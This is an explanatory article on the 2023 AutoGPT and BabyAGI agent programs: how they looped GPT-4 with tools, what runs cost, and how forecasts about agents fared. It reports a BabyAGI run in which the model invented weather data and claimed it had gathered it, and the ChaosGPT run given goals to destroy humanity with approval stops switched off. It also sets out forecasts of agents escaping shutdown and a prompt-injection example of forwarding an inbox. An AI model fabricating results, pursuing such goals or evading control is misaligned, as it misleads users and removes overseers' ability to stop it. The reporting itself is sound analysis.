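# The 2023 AutoGPT wave and the forecasts of autonomous AI agents that came too early

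## What an AI agent is and what its arrival would mean

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from a person, chooses its own steps towards it, acts through other software, and continues until it judges the goal met. Two small programs released in spring 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, were attempts to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-4 into an agent by running it in a loop. Many people concluded that autonomous agents had arrived or were months away, but the programs failed at most real tasks. Forecasters then made much the same prediction for 2024, and again for 2025. How wrong they were depends a good deal on what they meant by an agent and what they would have counted as its arrival.

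### What a language model does by itself

A language model continues text. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which the model will almost certainly continue with "mat". Both the input text, called the prompt, and the model's answer consist of tokens, which are word fragments turned into numbers. A chatbot works the same way. Its software writes out the conversation like the script of a play, stopping where the assistant's next line should begin, and the model continues the script.

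The model keeps nothing between one prompt and the next, so the software has to resend the whole conversation each time the user adds a line. The context window limits how much text the model can take in at once. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, compared the model's memory to a person's on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that text in the context window is like working memory, directly available, while what the model picked up in training is more like a vague memory of a book read last year.

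A model alone also has no way to act. It can write a convincing paragraph about hotels in Lisbon, but it cannot check whether any of them has a free room.

### Tools, a loop and memory

A language model only writes text, but it can use tools through a scaffold, which is ordinary code that acts on the model's requests. The scaffold gives the model a prompt that lists the available functions and explains how to request them. In Willison's example, the function looks up the weather in a city. If a user asks about San Francisco, the model replies with a short line in a fixed format that names the function and the city. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, which can then answer. This exchange is known as a tool call.

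An agent repeats this until the job is finished. Suppose a user wants three hotels in central Lisbon under €150 a night, with a written comparison. The scaffold builds a first prompt from the goal, a list of tools (search the web, open a page, save a file, finish) and the rules for requesting them. The model responds with a line of reasoning, that it needs candidates first, and a request for a search. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the end of the prompt and calls the model again with the whole text. This second call produces a request to open the first hotel's page, which lists a price of €140. The third call leads to a hotel at €190, and the fourth and fifth to two more, both under €150. At the sixth call the prompt contains three suitable hotels, so the model writes the comparison and a request to save it. The seventh call produces a request to finish, and the loop ends.

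The program opened a fourth page without being told to, because the €190 price had entered the text and the model's next line took account of it. *Building effective agents*, a guide that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2024, distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own steps, from workflows, in which a programmer's code fixes the path in advance. A workflow for the hotel job might take the first three search results, have the model summarise each, and include the €190 hotel unless the programmer had thought of that case. Anthropic nonetheless advised developers to use the simplest design that works, which often means no agent.

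Each call in the loop makes the model process the whole record again from the start. If the first prompt is 1,000 tokens long and every step adds 2,000, the seventh prompt is 13,000 tokens long, but the model has by then processed 49,000 in total. After fifty steps the total is 2.5 million. Providers reduce the expense by charging less for text they have processed recently. The record of a long job may also outgrow the context window. The scaffold then has to cut or summarise the record, or give the model tools for saving notes and looking them up later.

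Mistakes accumulate too. One of the hotel pages might give a price for different dates, and once that number is in the text, the model treats it as fact in every later step. If each step is right 95% of the time and no error is ever repaired, a seven-step job comes out right about 70% of the time and a fifty-step job about 8%. A good agent does better than this because it notices some of its errors and goes back, but it can only notice errors that its environment reveals. Anthropic therefore stresses that an agent needs "ground truth" at every step, such as the result of running code. Tests often catch faulty software, but a hotel comparison with a wrong price looks just like a correct one, so the model will signal that the job is finished either way.

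### The precursors of 2022

Researchers had published the main ingredients before AutoGPT appeared. In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) showed that large models solve more multi-step problems when the examples in the prompt spell out their reasoning. In one problem, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model replied 27 when the example in its prompt gave only an answer, but when the example included worked steps, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer. The benefit appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion or more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

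That October, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that alternated such reasoning with actions. The model wrote a thought, then an action, and received an observation, which is the cycle in the hotel example. For questions about Wikipedia, it could only search for an entry, look up a phrase on the page, or finish with an answer. The team mostly did no extra training and put a few worked examples in the prompt. On WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products, the model bought an item that met every requirement in 40% of 500 tests, compared with 30.1% for the same model without written thoughts and 59.6% for expert humans. On one set of Wikipedia questions, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning without actions. A characteristic fault was that the model would repeat the same thoughts and actions and fail to get out of the loop.

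*ReAct* gave later agents their basic pattern, but researchers dispute why it worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its success at planning tasks, such as a text game about household chores, to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task to be solved. The paper also finds that trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, worsen performance. If that is right, good scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) were poor evidence that agents could handle the open-ended goals users were invited to give AutoGPT, because no one has prepared similar examples for such goals.

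### Rival meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" is much older than language models and has never had an agreed definition. Willison has kept a public collection of definitions since 2024. It includes a 1994 survey by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who repeats a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses the people who build them. A standard textbook counts anything that acts in an environment as an agent, including thermostats and worms. The collection also includes a premature forecast made long before AutoGPT. In 1984, Steve Jobs predicted computers that would behave like "a little person inside that box" and expected them to start maturing in the late 1980s or early 1990s.

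Two current meanings of "agent" matter most for judging the forecasts. The first describes how a program is built. Willison had long avoided the word, and once received 211 definitions when he asked for them on Twitter. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model). A program built this way qualifies however badly it performs, so by this meaning agents existed as soon as somebody wrote such a loop. Willison reckons that a few dozen lines of code are enough for a simple one.

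Karpathy told Patel to think of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire". This defines an agent by what it can do, so a system built from loops and tools qualifies only if it is good enough to take over a colleague's work. Karpathy said the products of the day were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer competently, and could not remember from one day to the next what someone had told them.

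Much of the public discussion used phrases that fall somewhere between the two. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defined agents in January 2025 as "AI systems that can do work for you independently", without specifying what work or how well. Karpathy is content with the employee meaning, but Willison calls it his least favourite. He argues that software, unlike human staff, cannot take responsibility for what it does. This objection would apply equally to an agent that never made a mistake, so it has little to do with capability.

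### Four thresholds of arrival

Since people meant such different things, "agents have arrived" needs splitting into claims that evidence can settle. Four thresholds cover nearly everything that forecasters had in mind:

1. Use. Agent products exist and many people use them.
2. Bounded tasks. Agents usually finish tasks that have a clear end, unattended. The user states the goal and comes back to a usable result.
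3. Professional projects. Agents usually complete a skilled worker's whole project to a professional standard.
4. Company output. Agents measurably change what companies produce, or how many people and how much money it takes to produce it.

"Usually" here means in more than half of attempts.

Even the use threshold is hard to apply, because a large number of users can be a small share. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's own data to study Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work. It distinguishes delegating work to an agent from consulting a chatbot. Weekly users of Codex grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Yet among people with personal accounts who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% had used Codex; in organisations the share was 17.3%. By August Codex had about 20 million weekly users,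 according to the Chinese technology report *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (Huxiu, 2026). That was enough to pass the use threshold, though most people who used AI were still using it to chat.

Usage figures do not show whether the other thresholds have been met. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that about a quarter of a sample of individual Codex users had delegated at least one task that, by an automated estimate, would take an experienced person more than eight hours. This figure describes the tasks people requested and does not measure how often the results were usable.

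The evidence that an agent can do bounded tasks has to be a completion rate, preferably compared with a human one. ReAct completed 40% of WebShop tasks, but they were hard enough that human experts completed only 59.6%. The amount of supervision also matters, because an agent that needs a person to approve or correct every other step may save effort but has not finished the task unattended.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how well agents complete professional projects. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, game development and data analysis, each with the original brief and the work that a professional delivered. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. In October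 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. The index leaves out projects that require dealing with other people, so even a high score would not fully show that an agent could be Karpathy's employee, who must also ask questions and learn on the job.

Company output is the hardest to establish. In June 2026 the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens as in November 2025, but tokens measure how much text the models wrote, and a company can produce much more text without closing more contracts. Johnston and colleagues cite research in which large gains on single tasks carry over only partly into final output, because people at later stages still have to review and use the work. If an agent halves the time to write a program but approval takes as long as before, customers may notice little.

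The thresholds do not have to be crossed in a fixed order. A striking demonstration can attract many users to a product that seldom finishes a task. Companies could also change what they produce by giving agents thousands of small, bounded tasks, long before an agent can manage a whole project.

A single forecast can therefore come true at one threshold and fail at another. In October 2025, Willison had just accepted that 2025 was the year of agents when an interview appeared in which Karpathy suggested that the decade of agents would be a better name. Both men were discussing the same products, Claude Code and Codex. Willison (2025) recognized that their definitions differed. He agreed that agents able to replace a human were not coming that year, but said that coding agents that were good at running tools in a loop were "here already". The forecast "2025 will be the year of agents" was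 largely right if it meant that people would use agents, but not if it meant that agents would complete professional projects, where the best score that month was 2.5%.

A sceptic who said in 2023 that agents would not work may likewise have stayed right about projects for years after being proved wrong about bounded coding tasks. If a forecaster named an event and a date, the forecast should be judged against those. If the forecast was only that agents were coming, it is fair to look at what else the forecaster said agents would do. A sceptic's "never" or "not for a decade" should be read the same way.

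## How AutoGPT and BabyAGI worked and how they spread

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, as Guzman (2023) reported that day in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*. Within three weeks, two people had independently published programs that ran the model in a loop. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the Edinburgh company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT on 30 March. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the project's code repository to 16 March, two days after GPT-4 came out.

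The other program came from Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle. He had noticed a fad called HustleGPT, in which people asked ChatGPT to act as a start-up's co-founder and supply ideas, a business plan and marketing copy. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reports that Nakajima thought GPT-4 might be able to run the whole company. He posted a prototype on Twitter on 28 March, and a friend nicknamed it "babyAGI", after artificial general intelligence (AGI). A pared-down version followed on 2 April. On the *babyagi* page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Nakajima wrote that it had 140 lines, 35 of them blank or comments, and that he did not mean to imply that the program was AGI.

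Neither Richards nor Nakajima trained a model. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, a newsletter article from April 2023, pointed out that both programs repeatedly sent prompts to models that anyone could already pay to use. The loop added tools and notes but did not change GPT-4's ability to plan or notice its own mistakes. Some coverage obscured this, as when The Decoder, a technology news site, described AutoGPT as a program that could "automatically update itself". AutoGPT could write files and run code, but running it did not change the model.

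The first goals were very ambitious. Richards demonstrated AutoGPT with an AI meant to develop and run businesses to increase its owner's net worth, and Nakajima told his prototype to start and grow a mobile AI company. But on the *Auto-GPT* GitHub page, the developers called it "just an experiment", warned that it might do badly in real business settings, and asked users to share their results if it did well.

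### BabyAGI's task list

BabyAGI keeps a list of tasks and works through it from the top. The user supplies an objective and a first task, such as "Make a todo list". After each task, the program prompts the model to suggest new tasks and then to reorder the list. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* gives the prompts and code for a version rebuilt from the company's components for linking model calls.

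Each cycle uses three prompts:

- The execution prompt begins "You are an AI who performs one task based on the following objective". It then gives the objective, a list of earlier tasks and the task to do now.
- The task-creation prompt contains the objective, the latest result, the task that produced it and the tasks still waiting. It asks for new tasks that do not overlap with the waiting ones.
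- The prioritisation prompt asks the model to reorder the list to suit "the ultimate objective of your team", and adds "Do not remove any tasks."

Each of these three functions sends one prompt to the same model and returns the answer, though Nakajima's code labels them agents and the last prompt mentions a team.

The program also stores every result in a vector store, a database that finds texts by similarity of meaning. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers (1,536 in LangChain's port), and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To search, the program converts the query in the same way and picks the entries whose lists are closest to the query's. Nakajima used Pinecone, a commercial service, to store and search the results, while LangChain used a free library that runs on the user's own computer.

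In outline, the whole program is:

```
tasks = ["Make a todo list"]
repeat forever:
    task    = take the first item off tasks
    context = names of the 5 past tasks whose results
              are most similar to the objective
    result  = model(objective, context, task)         # execute
    store result, labelled with the task's name
    new     = model(objective, task, result, tasks)   # create tasks
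    tasks   = model(objective, tasks + new)           # prioritise
```

When the port builds the context, it searches the stored results but copies only the names of the matching tasks into the execution prompt. The prompt therefore shows that an earlier step gathered some data, but not what the data were. The task-creation prompt includes the latest result in full, but that result reaches later steps only if a new task happens to mention it.

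LangChain ran the port for three cycles with the objective "Write a weather report for SF today". In the first cycle, the model responded to the task "Make a todo list" with four steps, which the other two prompts turned into five tasks. The next task was to gather the expected temperature range. The program had no way to look anything up, so the model made up a forecast of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit and reported that it had gathered the data. For the third task, checking current conditions, the model gave the day's range as 60 to 70 degrees. Its prompt included the name of the task that had produced the earlier range, but not the range itself.

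In LangChain's run, nine tasks were waiting by the start of the third cycle, up from five one cycle before. No step in the program checks whether the weather report exists yet. Each cycle removes one task from the list and adds however many the model proposes, and the prioritisation prompt forbids dropping any. The run stopped only because the programmer had set a limit of three cycles. Nakajima had GPT-4 write a description of his prototype from its code, in the style of a research paper. *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications* lists "system overload" among the risks, in case new tasks pile up faster than the system completes them.

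As Kahn notes, Nakajima's original version did not carry out the actions the model described. If the model wrote that it would email a customer, the program saved that sentence as a result and went on to the next task. Under a strict definition, an agent must act through other software, so the first BabyAGI was a planner rather than an agent. Other developers, including LangChain, soon added web search and other tools.

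### AutoGPT's commands

AutoGPT could take actions from the start, and most of its design concerns which actions the model may request and in what form. According to Latent Space, AutoGPT had 7,300 lines of code in April 2023, when BabyAGI had grown to about 800.

The user begins by giving the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) gives the example of an agent named VueGPT, whose role is to build websites with the Vue programming framework and whose job is to make a to-do list site. The program adds these details to a long fixed prompt. An early copy on Val Town, a code-sharing site, starts with the model's constraints. Its short-term memory holds about 4,000 words, so it should save important information to files immediately. It should also expect "No user assistance" and use only the listed commands.

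That copy then lists sixteen commands. The model can use them to search Google, open a web page to answer a question, read, write and delete files, and write, test and run Python code. It can also start helper agents that run on the cheaper GPT-3.5, send them messages and delete them. The last command, "task_complete", lets the model shut the program down when it chooses, which BabyAGI has no way to do. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), a copy dated 19 April, also includes a command to do nothing. Both copies include instructions to the model to criticise its own behaviour, reflect on past decisions, and finish in as few steps as possible because "Every command has a cost".

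The model must reply in JSON, a text format for labelled data that ordinary code can read. The labels are fixed:

- **thoughts:** the idea for this step
- **reasoning:** why it makes sense
- **plan:** a short bulleted list of the longer-term plan
- **criticism:** "constructive self-criticism"
- **speak:** a summary for the user, which the program can read aloud
- **command:** the name of one command and its arguments

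Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT* traces this format to ReAct, which had alternated written thoughts with actions the year before. The reasoning and plan come before the command so that they are already part of the text the model is continuing when it writes the command. But the format can only make the model fill in each field, not ensure that the content is useful. In VueGPT's first step, for example, the thought was to look for updates to Vue, the command was a Google search for the latest version, and the criticism was "None".

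The loop itself is short:

```
prompt  = name + role + goals + constraints + commands + reply format
history = ["I was created"]
repeat:
    reply = model(prompt, related memories, recent history,
                  "Determine which next command to use ...")
    show the thoughts, plan, criticism and command to the user
    unless in continuous mode:
        wait for approval, typed feedback or an order to quit
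    if the command is task_complete: stop
    result = run(command)
    add reply and result to history and to the memory store
```

LangChain's *AutoGPT* documentation has a port of AutoGPT attempting the same San Francisco weather report as BabyAGI, but with a search tool. In its first reply, the model wrote that it had no current weather information in short-term memory and proposed a search. In the BabyAGI run, the model had no such tool and made up the data. The runs show how much depended on giving the model a real action to request, but not which loop was better, because they used different models and tools.

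Memory was the tightest constraint. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4* page, the standard model had a context window of 8,192 tokens, which the Lisbon hotel search would have exceeded on the fifth call. AutoGPT therefore sent only the most recent exchanges in full, plus older passages retrieved from the memory store for their similarity to those exchanges. The model could use other earlier information only if it had saved it to a file and then reopened the file.

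By default, AutoGPT kept its memory in a plain file on the user's computer, but users could switch to Pinecone or one of several other databases. Xiao thought these databases were pointless at this scale because a faster search saved almost no time. Comparing a query with each of 10,000 stored entries takes less than a second, while a single call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds. AutoGPT also normally wiped its memory each time it started, so it did not build up experience from one job to the next.

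AutoGPT was promoted as fully autonomous, but in its normal mode it stopped before every action. The user could enter "y" to approve one command, "y -N" to approve the next N, or "n" to quit, or could type a correction. Continuous mode removed these stops. The developers marked it with skulls, wrote that it was "NOT recommended", and warned that it might run forever or do things the user would not have authorised. They also suggested using a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, for jobs where security mattered. Latent Space called continuous mode "very likely to go wrong" and said it needed close watching. In practice, users had to supervise the program in either mode, by approving its steps or by being ready to stop it.

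### What a run cost

The programs were free, but every call to the model went on the user's OpenAI bill. OpenAI's *Pricing* (2023) listed GPT-4 at $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of answer, and put 1,000 tokens at about 750 words. Suppose a step sends 6,000 tokens, which covers the fixed prompt, some memories and the recent history, and gets back 500:

- prompt: 6,000 × $0.03 / 1,000 = $0.18
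- answer: 500 × $0.06 / 1,000 = $0.03
- one step: $0.21
- fifty steps: $10.50

Six-sevenths of the cost is for text that the program sends, and much of that text is the same at every step. The small context window at least capped this cost. If GPT-4 could have read the whole growing record at each step of a fifty-step job like the hotel search, the prompts would have totaled 2.5 million tokens, or $75 at the same price.

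Xiao's own estimate was higher, at $14.40 for a small task. He assumed that such a task takes about fifty steps and that each step fills an 8,000-token window, four-fifths of it with prompt, at a cost of $0.288 per step. He gave no data for the number of steps, so both totals illustrate the scale of the cost and are not measured averages.

Ten or fifteen dollars would have been a low price for a finished piece of professional work, but OpenAI charged the same for a run that failed. At $10.50 a run, if one attempt in five succeeds, each usable result costs $52.50, plus the time spent reading the four failures. Xiao also objected that AutoGPT could not save a successful chain of actions as a procedure and rerun it with one word changed. A programmer who automates a job has to work out the method only once, but a user who had paid $14.40 for AutoGPT to find a Christmas recipe had to pay it again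 for a Thanksgiving recipe.

Continuous mode could make the bill much larger. At ten seconds a call, a program left running for eight hours could make 2,880 calls and cost about $600 if no spending limit stopped it. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidental charges were the most immediate risk of these programs. Both programs' developers warned users about the expense. AutoGPT also had a GPT-3.5-only setting for people who did not yet have access to GPT-4, so some people tried the program without ever seeing it run on GPT-4, the model that had inspired it.

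### ChaosGPT

The most notorious AutoGPT run appeared in a YouTube video on 5 April 2023. An unnamed user had set up a modified copy called ChaosGPT with five goals. According to The Quint, an Indian news site, these were to wipe out humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, control people through manipulation, and become immortal. The user gave it the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", and according to The Decoder it ran on GPT-3.5. The user switched on continuous mode after seeing the warning about it.

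ChaosGPT approached its task much as VueGPT had approached its website. It generated a plan to find the most destructive weapons available to humans, and searched the web for nuclear weapons. It then tried to recruit other AI agents to help with the research, but failed, according to Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, published on 7 April, reported that ChaosGPT's total effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The video had more than 119,000 views.

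AutoGPT did not check the goals that users typed in. It put them into the prompt as text, so any refusal had to come from the model. Models did sometimes refuse. According to Latent Space, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, noted with approval that BabyAGI would not turn the world into paperclips when someone told it to. But ChaosGPT's role text asked the model to play a villain, and it did. The result was harmless because a search for nuclear weapons only returns web pages and the model had no workable idea of what to do next. The episode is better evidence that users could easily give such a loop a harmful goal than that ChaosGPT itself was dangerous.

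### Stars, browser versions and investors

AutoGPT's popularity is easiest to follow through GitHub stars, which users give to a project, usually to bookmark it or show approval. On 13 April 2023, Xiao reported that it had gained 44,000 stars in seven days. That month it topped the trending lists on GitHub and Twitter, far ahead of every other open-source AI project. In *The Future of Work*, a conference talk, the AutoGPT team (Richards, Naihin and van der Leer, 2023) said that the project had 150,000 stars by October and that no repository had reached 100,000 faster.

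The growth then slowed sharply. Ecosyste.ms recorded 161,310 stars in April 2024, and AI Engineer's *AutoGPT* (2026) gives about 186,900 for August 2026. Four-fifths of the stars had therefore arrived in the first six or seven months, and the project gained fewer in the nearly three years after that than in one week of April 2023. People starred AutoGPT because of what they had heard about it or hoped for, often before they got it to run.

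To run it, users had to install Python, copy commands into a terminal and set up a paid OpenAI account. The instructions even explained how to open a command window, which suggests that many newcomers were not programmers. Browser versions removed most of this work. The best known was AgentGPT, where a visitor typed a goal into a web page and watched the steps appear. It gained more than 100,000 daily users in a week, according to TheNote's *After AgentGPT’s success, Reworkd pivots to web-scraping AI agents*. One of its makers, writing on Product Hunt's *Reworkd* page, claimed a million users within a few months. If so, agent products came close to passing the use threshold in 2023, at least among enthusiasts. But the makers did not publish how many users came back, so it is unclear how many relied on the free site rather than just trying it.

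National and business media covered the story within days. By the time Kahn's article appeared in *Fortune* on 15 April, people had posted videos of the programs looking for sales leads, researching products, preparing podcasts and debugging software. Most of these clips showed an agent at work, but few showed whether anyone could use what it produced.

The attention also drew helpers, and by October more than 460 people had contributed to AutoGPT's code and its online community had 47,000 members. In the early months someone proposed a change every two hours, and the team had no reliable way to tell whether a given change made the agent better or worse. The developers told users to avoid the newest version of the code because it was often broken.

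The team ended its October talk by announcing a $12 million investment from Redpoint Ventures. Redpoint's *AutoGPT* page lists it as a seed investment, usually the first stage of venture funding, when investors mostly back a team and an idea. The new company hired most of the project's maintainers and promised to build the best open-source generalist agent in the world.

Its main product is now the more conventional AutoGPT Platform, where users build workflows from blocks that connect AI models to outside services, with conditions and branches they can inspect. This is closer to what Anthropic calls a workflow than to a model choosing its own steps. The company still offers the original program as AutoGPT Classic. AgentGPT's makers decided that general agents were too broad a business and turned to collecting data from websites. Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in September 2024, as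 Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI* page records, and used its old address for a different experimental framework.

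## What people forecast about agents in spring 2023

Most people who wrote excitedly about AutoGPT and BabyAGI gave no dates. They said that agents were the future or that their minds were blown, which no later event could prove wrong. A few writers published more specific forecasts between late March and mid-May 2023, when hardly anyone had used the programs for more than a few weeks. Some of these writers admitted that they were guessing.

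### Agents within a year

The boldest forecast came from the entrepreneur Siqi Chen (2023) on 27 March, three days before AutoGPT's release. Chen repeated hearsay that GPT-5 would finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to achieve AGI. Chen also addressed the objection that a language model waits for a prompt and has no goals. The answer was to give it a goal and run it in a loop, with GPT-5 as the model and ChatGPT's plugins as its tools. Chen's example was an "AI founder" experiment with a task list like BabyAGI's. The forecast was hard to disprove, because Chen predicted that people would argue about whether GPT-5 was AGI and concluded from this that it would be.

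Seth Herd's *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) had offered a more careful argument for fast progress by 12 April. Herd expected "an internet full of LLM-bots 'thinking' up and doing stuff within a year", meaning by about April 2024. Herd thought that much of human intelligence comes from splitting a problem into parts and going back over one's own thoughts, and that a loop lets a language model do the same. In Herd's account, the loop adds executive function (holding on to a goal and directing work towards it), reflection, and episodic memory (memory of particular past events). Herd thought it "very likely" that these additions would greatly raise the model's effective intelligence.

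Herd was also impressed that BabyAGI had taken about three days to build, with GPT-4 writing the code, and thought improvements might come just as easily. Developers could combine the loop with other new techniques, such as HuggingGPT, in which GPT-4 had learned to use other software from about 40 examples.

The comparison with human memory overstated the abilities of programs like LangChain's port of BabyAGI, whose memory returned only the names of earlier tasks. Herd conceded that the existing versions seemed "pretty limited and error-prone" and said that the forecast was about the near future. The post opens with a warning that Herd's head was spinning and that the predictions were uncertain. They are also hard to score because Herd gave no number of bots. The internet could be full of bots without any of them finishing a useful job, so the forecast is closest to the use threshold.

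Some coverage treated agents as already usable. On 15 April, Kahn wrote in *Fortune* that readers could use BabyAGI to run a campaign to gain Twitter followers, or to "create and run a content marketing business". Kahn also suggested that free programs like this might threaten Adept and Inflection, start-ups that had raised $415 million and $225 million respectively to build commercial AI assistants. The free programs would be a threat only if they could soon do much of what the start-ups were trying to build.

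### A product now, independence later

In April 2023, the newsletter Latent Space listed four kinds of AI product that it described as already proven, each an opportunity worth more than $100 million: writing tools, image generators, assistants for office workers and programmers, and conversational AI such as ChatGPT. It then announced that "The fifth killer app is here, and it is Autonomous Agents". A killer app is a use so attractive that people adopt a technology just for that, as they bought early personal computers to run spreadsheets.

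Yet the article also put agents in 2023 about where self-driving cars had been in 2015, with the user's hands still on the wheel. Its timetable followed the car industry's scale of driving automation, on which the driver gives up one duty at a time. Over the next decade, users would hand over some of the steering, then the monitoring, and then the job of stepping in when something went wrong. In the decade after that, the ratio would shift from many people per AI to many AIs per person. Together, the two claims imply that agents were worth building a business on in 2023 but that people would have to watch them until about 2033.

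The author is more pessimistic in the notes at the end, asking whether a fully independent agent might be as hard to build as AGI. The author compares the problem to self-driving cars, "perpetually 5 years away", which Uber and Apple had given up on. The notes also include undated forecasts of platforms for agents, fleets of agents and social networks of AIs.

Andrej Karpathy was enthusiastic about agents in this period but gave no dates. According to Latent Space, he called AutoGPTs the "next frontier of prompt engineering", meaning the craft of writing text that gets good work out of a model. The newsletter also quotes him as saying that GPT models, unlike people, are "completely unaware of their own strengths and limitations", including their finite context window, their poor mental arithmetic, and the risk that one unlucky answer will send them off course. This helps explain why he saw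 agents as a matter of prompting, since a programmer can write some of the missing information into the prompt.

Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, told Kahn that autonomous agents were in their "early days" but an exciting opportunity. He gave no date either, but he thought their future depended on which jobs suited them and on how reliably they could handle the "long tail of tasks", the wide variety of unusual requests that users make once a product is open to everyone.

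### Mowshowitz's list

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, published the longest set of forecasts that April in *On AutoGPT*. He wrote that the program had so far accomplished "absolutely nothing", though he added that some users said it was good at market research and that it perhaps saved them from prompting GPT-4 so often. He was struck by how few people were bragging about results, given how many were bragging about the program.

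He still expected rapid improvement, because nobody had yet tried the obvious fixes. He described AutoGPT as a system that keeps splitting a job until each piece is small enough for the model to do directly. Once the model can reliably do larger pieces, the system can combine those into larger jobs, and so on. In the Lisbon example, an agent that never misreads a hotel's price could treat "get the price" as a single step. If it could then compare three hotels without fail, planning a trip might take only a handful of steps.

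Mowshowitz apologised for giving few dates, since he could not tell whether to think in weeks, months or years, and expected to change his mind about much of the list by the end of May. These are the forecasts specific enough to check:

| Forecast | When |
|---|---|
| AutoGPT and its relatives stay severely limited and deserve to be called overhyped, with no string of major accomplishments or major incidents | In the short term |
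| The most successful agents do bounded tasks with clear subtasks, rely on a known set of tricks, and often need people to check for errors | Relatively soon, and for a while |
| Microsoft's and Google's office assistants overshadow agents and keep a human in the loop | For "a good while" |
| Economically important effects begin | With a model like GPT-4.5, or in about a year if that takes long |
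| The first agents are "set loose" on the internet with no way for humans to control them or shut them down | By the end of 2023 |
| Online game worlds appear in which language models play the characters | Early ones within a few months, a popular one within the year, many in 2024 |
| Chatbots start an agent, or offer to, when a user asks for something | No date |
| Prompt injection becomes a major problem | No date |
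| Agents lose people larger and larger sums of money, and at least one widely used system turns out to have been unfit for release | No date; the second part only "likely" |
| Agents become "much more robust, and a lot scarier" | With GPT-5 |

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. An agent that handles a user's email might open a message telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and treat this as part of its task. Mowshowitz thought that anyone who ignored this danger and gave an agent free access to the internet or their email would probably regret it.

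The forecast for the end of 2023 is strict because it requires an agent that nobody can shut down, which needs a model running somewhere its owner can't reach. ChaosGPT ran in continuous mode, but its user could stop it with a keystroke, and OpenAI could have cut off the account that paid for its model. The economic forecast, which comes closest to the company output threshold, is looser because Mowshowitz did not say how large an effect would count as important.

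Mowshowitz also discussed a test that Amjad Masad, the head of the programming company Replit, had proposed: "The ultimate test for an LLM agent is to make money." Mowshowitz liked it as a possible warning sign but first wanted to settle the terms, such as whether the profit was legal, whether it lasted, and how much direction the agent had needed. He asked whether anyone would commit in advance to treating a pass as a reason to worry. A similar commitment would have been useful for optimists, since few of them had said what result would disappoint them.

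### Were the demonstrations genuine?

Several people who looked closely at the demonstrations were unimpressed. On 29 April, Joshua Browder, chief executive of the consumer-rights company DoNotPay, said he had given AutoGPT access to his bank, financial statements, credit report and email. The agent reportedly haggled with an employee of the cable company Comcast in a live chat and won a $100 credit and 20% off, with a dozen other disputes still open. New Atlas' *The insane promise* called this fine marketing, doubted that AutoGPT could do it unaided, and suspected that Browder's own app had done most of the work. Browder wrote in his post that he was working through a chat product that DoNotPay was still building.

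A demonstration can also mislead without any hidden help. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an article on the website of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Dan Chen called the demos "sweet" but cherry-picked. If an agent succeeds in one run out of ten and its user posts only that run, the video is genuine but is almost no evidence of how often the agent succeeds. In some demonstrations, it was hard to tell success from failure. Lifehacker describes one in which Sully Omar posed as a shoe company and asked AutoGPT for the top five competitors in waterproof shoes. The program even allowed that some reviews might be "biased or fake". A viewer could see that this was sensible, but would have had to redo the research to know whether the five names were right.

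Jim Fan, an AI scientist at Nvidia, called AutoGPT a "fun experiment", and Xiao judged it unsuitable for real-world applications. Both were assessing the software as it was in April 2023, so their judgments don't contradict Herd's forecast for the following year.

### Constantin's case against agents with goals of their own

Sarah Constantin, who writes about science and technology, also gave a reason to doubt the later versions in her April 2023 essay *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*. According to Mowshowitz's reply to the essay, she agreed with people who fear AI that a powerful machine pursuing its own goals would threaten human survival, that people could in principle build one, and that stopping it would be very hard or impossible. But she thought nobody was close to building one. She did not expect it in the 2020s, and thought it "likely not in the 2030s" either.

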